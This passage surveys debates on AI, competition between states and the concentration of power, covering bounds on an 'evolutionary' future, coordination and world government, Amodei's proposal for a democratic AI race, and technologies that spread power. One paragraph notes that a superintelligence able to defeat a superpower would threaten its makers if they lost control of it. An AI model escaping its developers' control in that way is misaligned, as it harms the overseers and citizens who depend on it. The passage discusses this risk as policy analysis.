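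A government might also have less exotic handicaps. It might refuse to lie or to use a strategy that requires tyranny, spend heavily to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to think while its rivals act. These restraints are part of what makes liberal societies worth having, but a rival could save money or time by abandoning them.

Carlsmith also thinks the success of liberal societies over the past century is too small a sample to show that no other system could beat them. If the two world wars and the Cold War were three independent contests, a side with an even chance in each would win all three one time in eight. All three also took place when armies and industries needed very large numbers of people.

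Goldstein and Salib dispute Carlsmith's assumption that a good future requires people with good values to have some power. They argue that markets improve welfare even when the people in them are selfish. But markets respond to whoever has money. Carlsmith imagines a world with no conscious beings, where a machine that wants staples and another that wants paper clips both gain by trading. Goldstein and Salib measure welfare mainly by whether agents get what they prefer. They concede that the danger is greater if welfare depends on something else, such as pleasure or friendship.

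### Competition or choice

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require limits on competition, but he finds the possible limits frightening, such as bans on creating certain kinds of minds or controls on reproduction and technological progress. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what it would take to impose such limits. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which fed larger populations that could take land from foragers whether or not anyone preferred the new way of life.

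Assadi sees three ways to avoid such a future. A world government could forbid harmful practices that give an advantage. States could agree to avoid them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors, as the people of the remote Andaman Islands could before ships reached them.

He uses these conditions to calculate a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

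If someone thinks the three ways out of an evolutionary future have a 70%, 60% and 50% chance of failing, the chance of that future is at least 21%. To get it below 1%, they would have to be about 80% confident in each way out.

In the calculation, competition always prevails when all three conditions are absent. This assumption may be too strong, since countries already keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. For example, many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi answers that countries may be able to keep such practices only temporarily. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every disadvantageous practice. If growth and invention eventually stopped, competition would have time to eliminate them.

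Coordination without a central authority sometimes works. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside enforcer. Assadi suggests that states might similarly deposit money they would lose by breaking a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it.

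But a partner can sabotage a shared machine. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for checking that two countries were dismantling nuclear warheads. The software had to look trustworthy to expert judges but accept fake warheads. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead.

A world government would make such agreements unnecessary, but it might become a tyranny with no rivals. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere. Its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Assadi thinks coordination among states may be more promising.

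Goldstein and Salib object even to a milder pause, the "long reflection" that Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed, in which humanity would spend a long time deciding what to value before it did anything irreversible. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 300 times larger in two centuries, and preventing changes on that scale could require a lot of coercion.

### Winning a race

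Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to work to stay ahead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace in the same way. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, and it may especially help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance.

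Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of advanced chips, limit its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei's company would probably have a large part in this effort, so he has a stake in the proposal.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, rivals would have a motive to attack that country's data centres before it finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower would also be a grave threat to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming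 power over their fellow citizens.

The last point exposes a gap in the competition claim, because a democratic country could outlast its rivals and still cease to be a democracy.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that both hold back and will race only if it expects the other to. If so, inspections could prevent a race by showing each state that the other is keeping its word. But leaders who are sure they can control superintelligence might race even if their rival has stopped. The argument is also weaker if AI improves gradually, because it might then give no country a decisive lead.

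### Favouring technologies that spread power

Rudolf Laine, who helped develop the comparison between AI and oil states, suggests changing which technologies arrive first by having inventors concentrate on those that protect people from coercion or make them less dependent on a central authority. Early choices can matter. Solar panels, for example, were once expensive devices for satellites but became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them.

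Encryption is one of his favourite examples, because a message that takes almost no effort to encrypt can take a supercomputer centuries to crack. He also recommends faster vaccine production and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, partly because a government could use the fear of engineered diseases to justify taking more power. He wants people to be able to run private AI models in shared data centres without the data centres' owners seeing their data, and he works on a company that pursues a similar vision of AI.

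Critics reply that encryption is little use to someone the police can beat until he reveals the password. Encryption can also hide crimes, including cruelty to digital minds if people ever create them. One critic argues that rulers have shared power when ordinary people could threaten them, so tools for hiding will not be enough. Another doubts that inventors can steer AI very far, since its progress has depended heavily on huge amounts of computing power and data, which favour large organisations. Many people may also give up control for convenience.

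Sharing some technologies widely would be dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This preserved their own dominance, but a world in which every government or militia had such weapons would hardly be freer. Sharing vaccines is much less dangerous, so governments would need to decide case by case how widely to share a technology.
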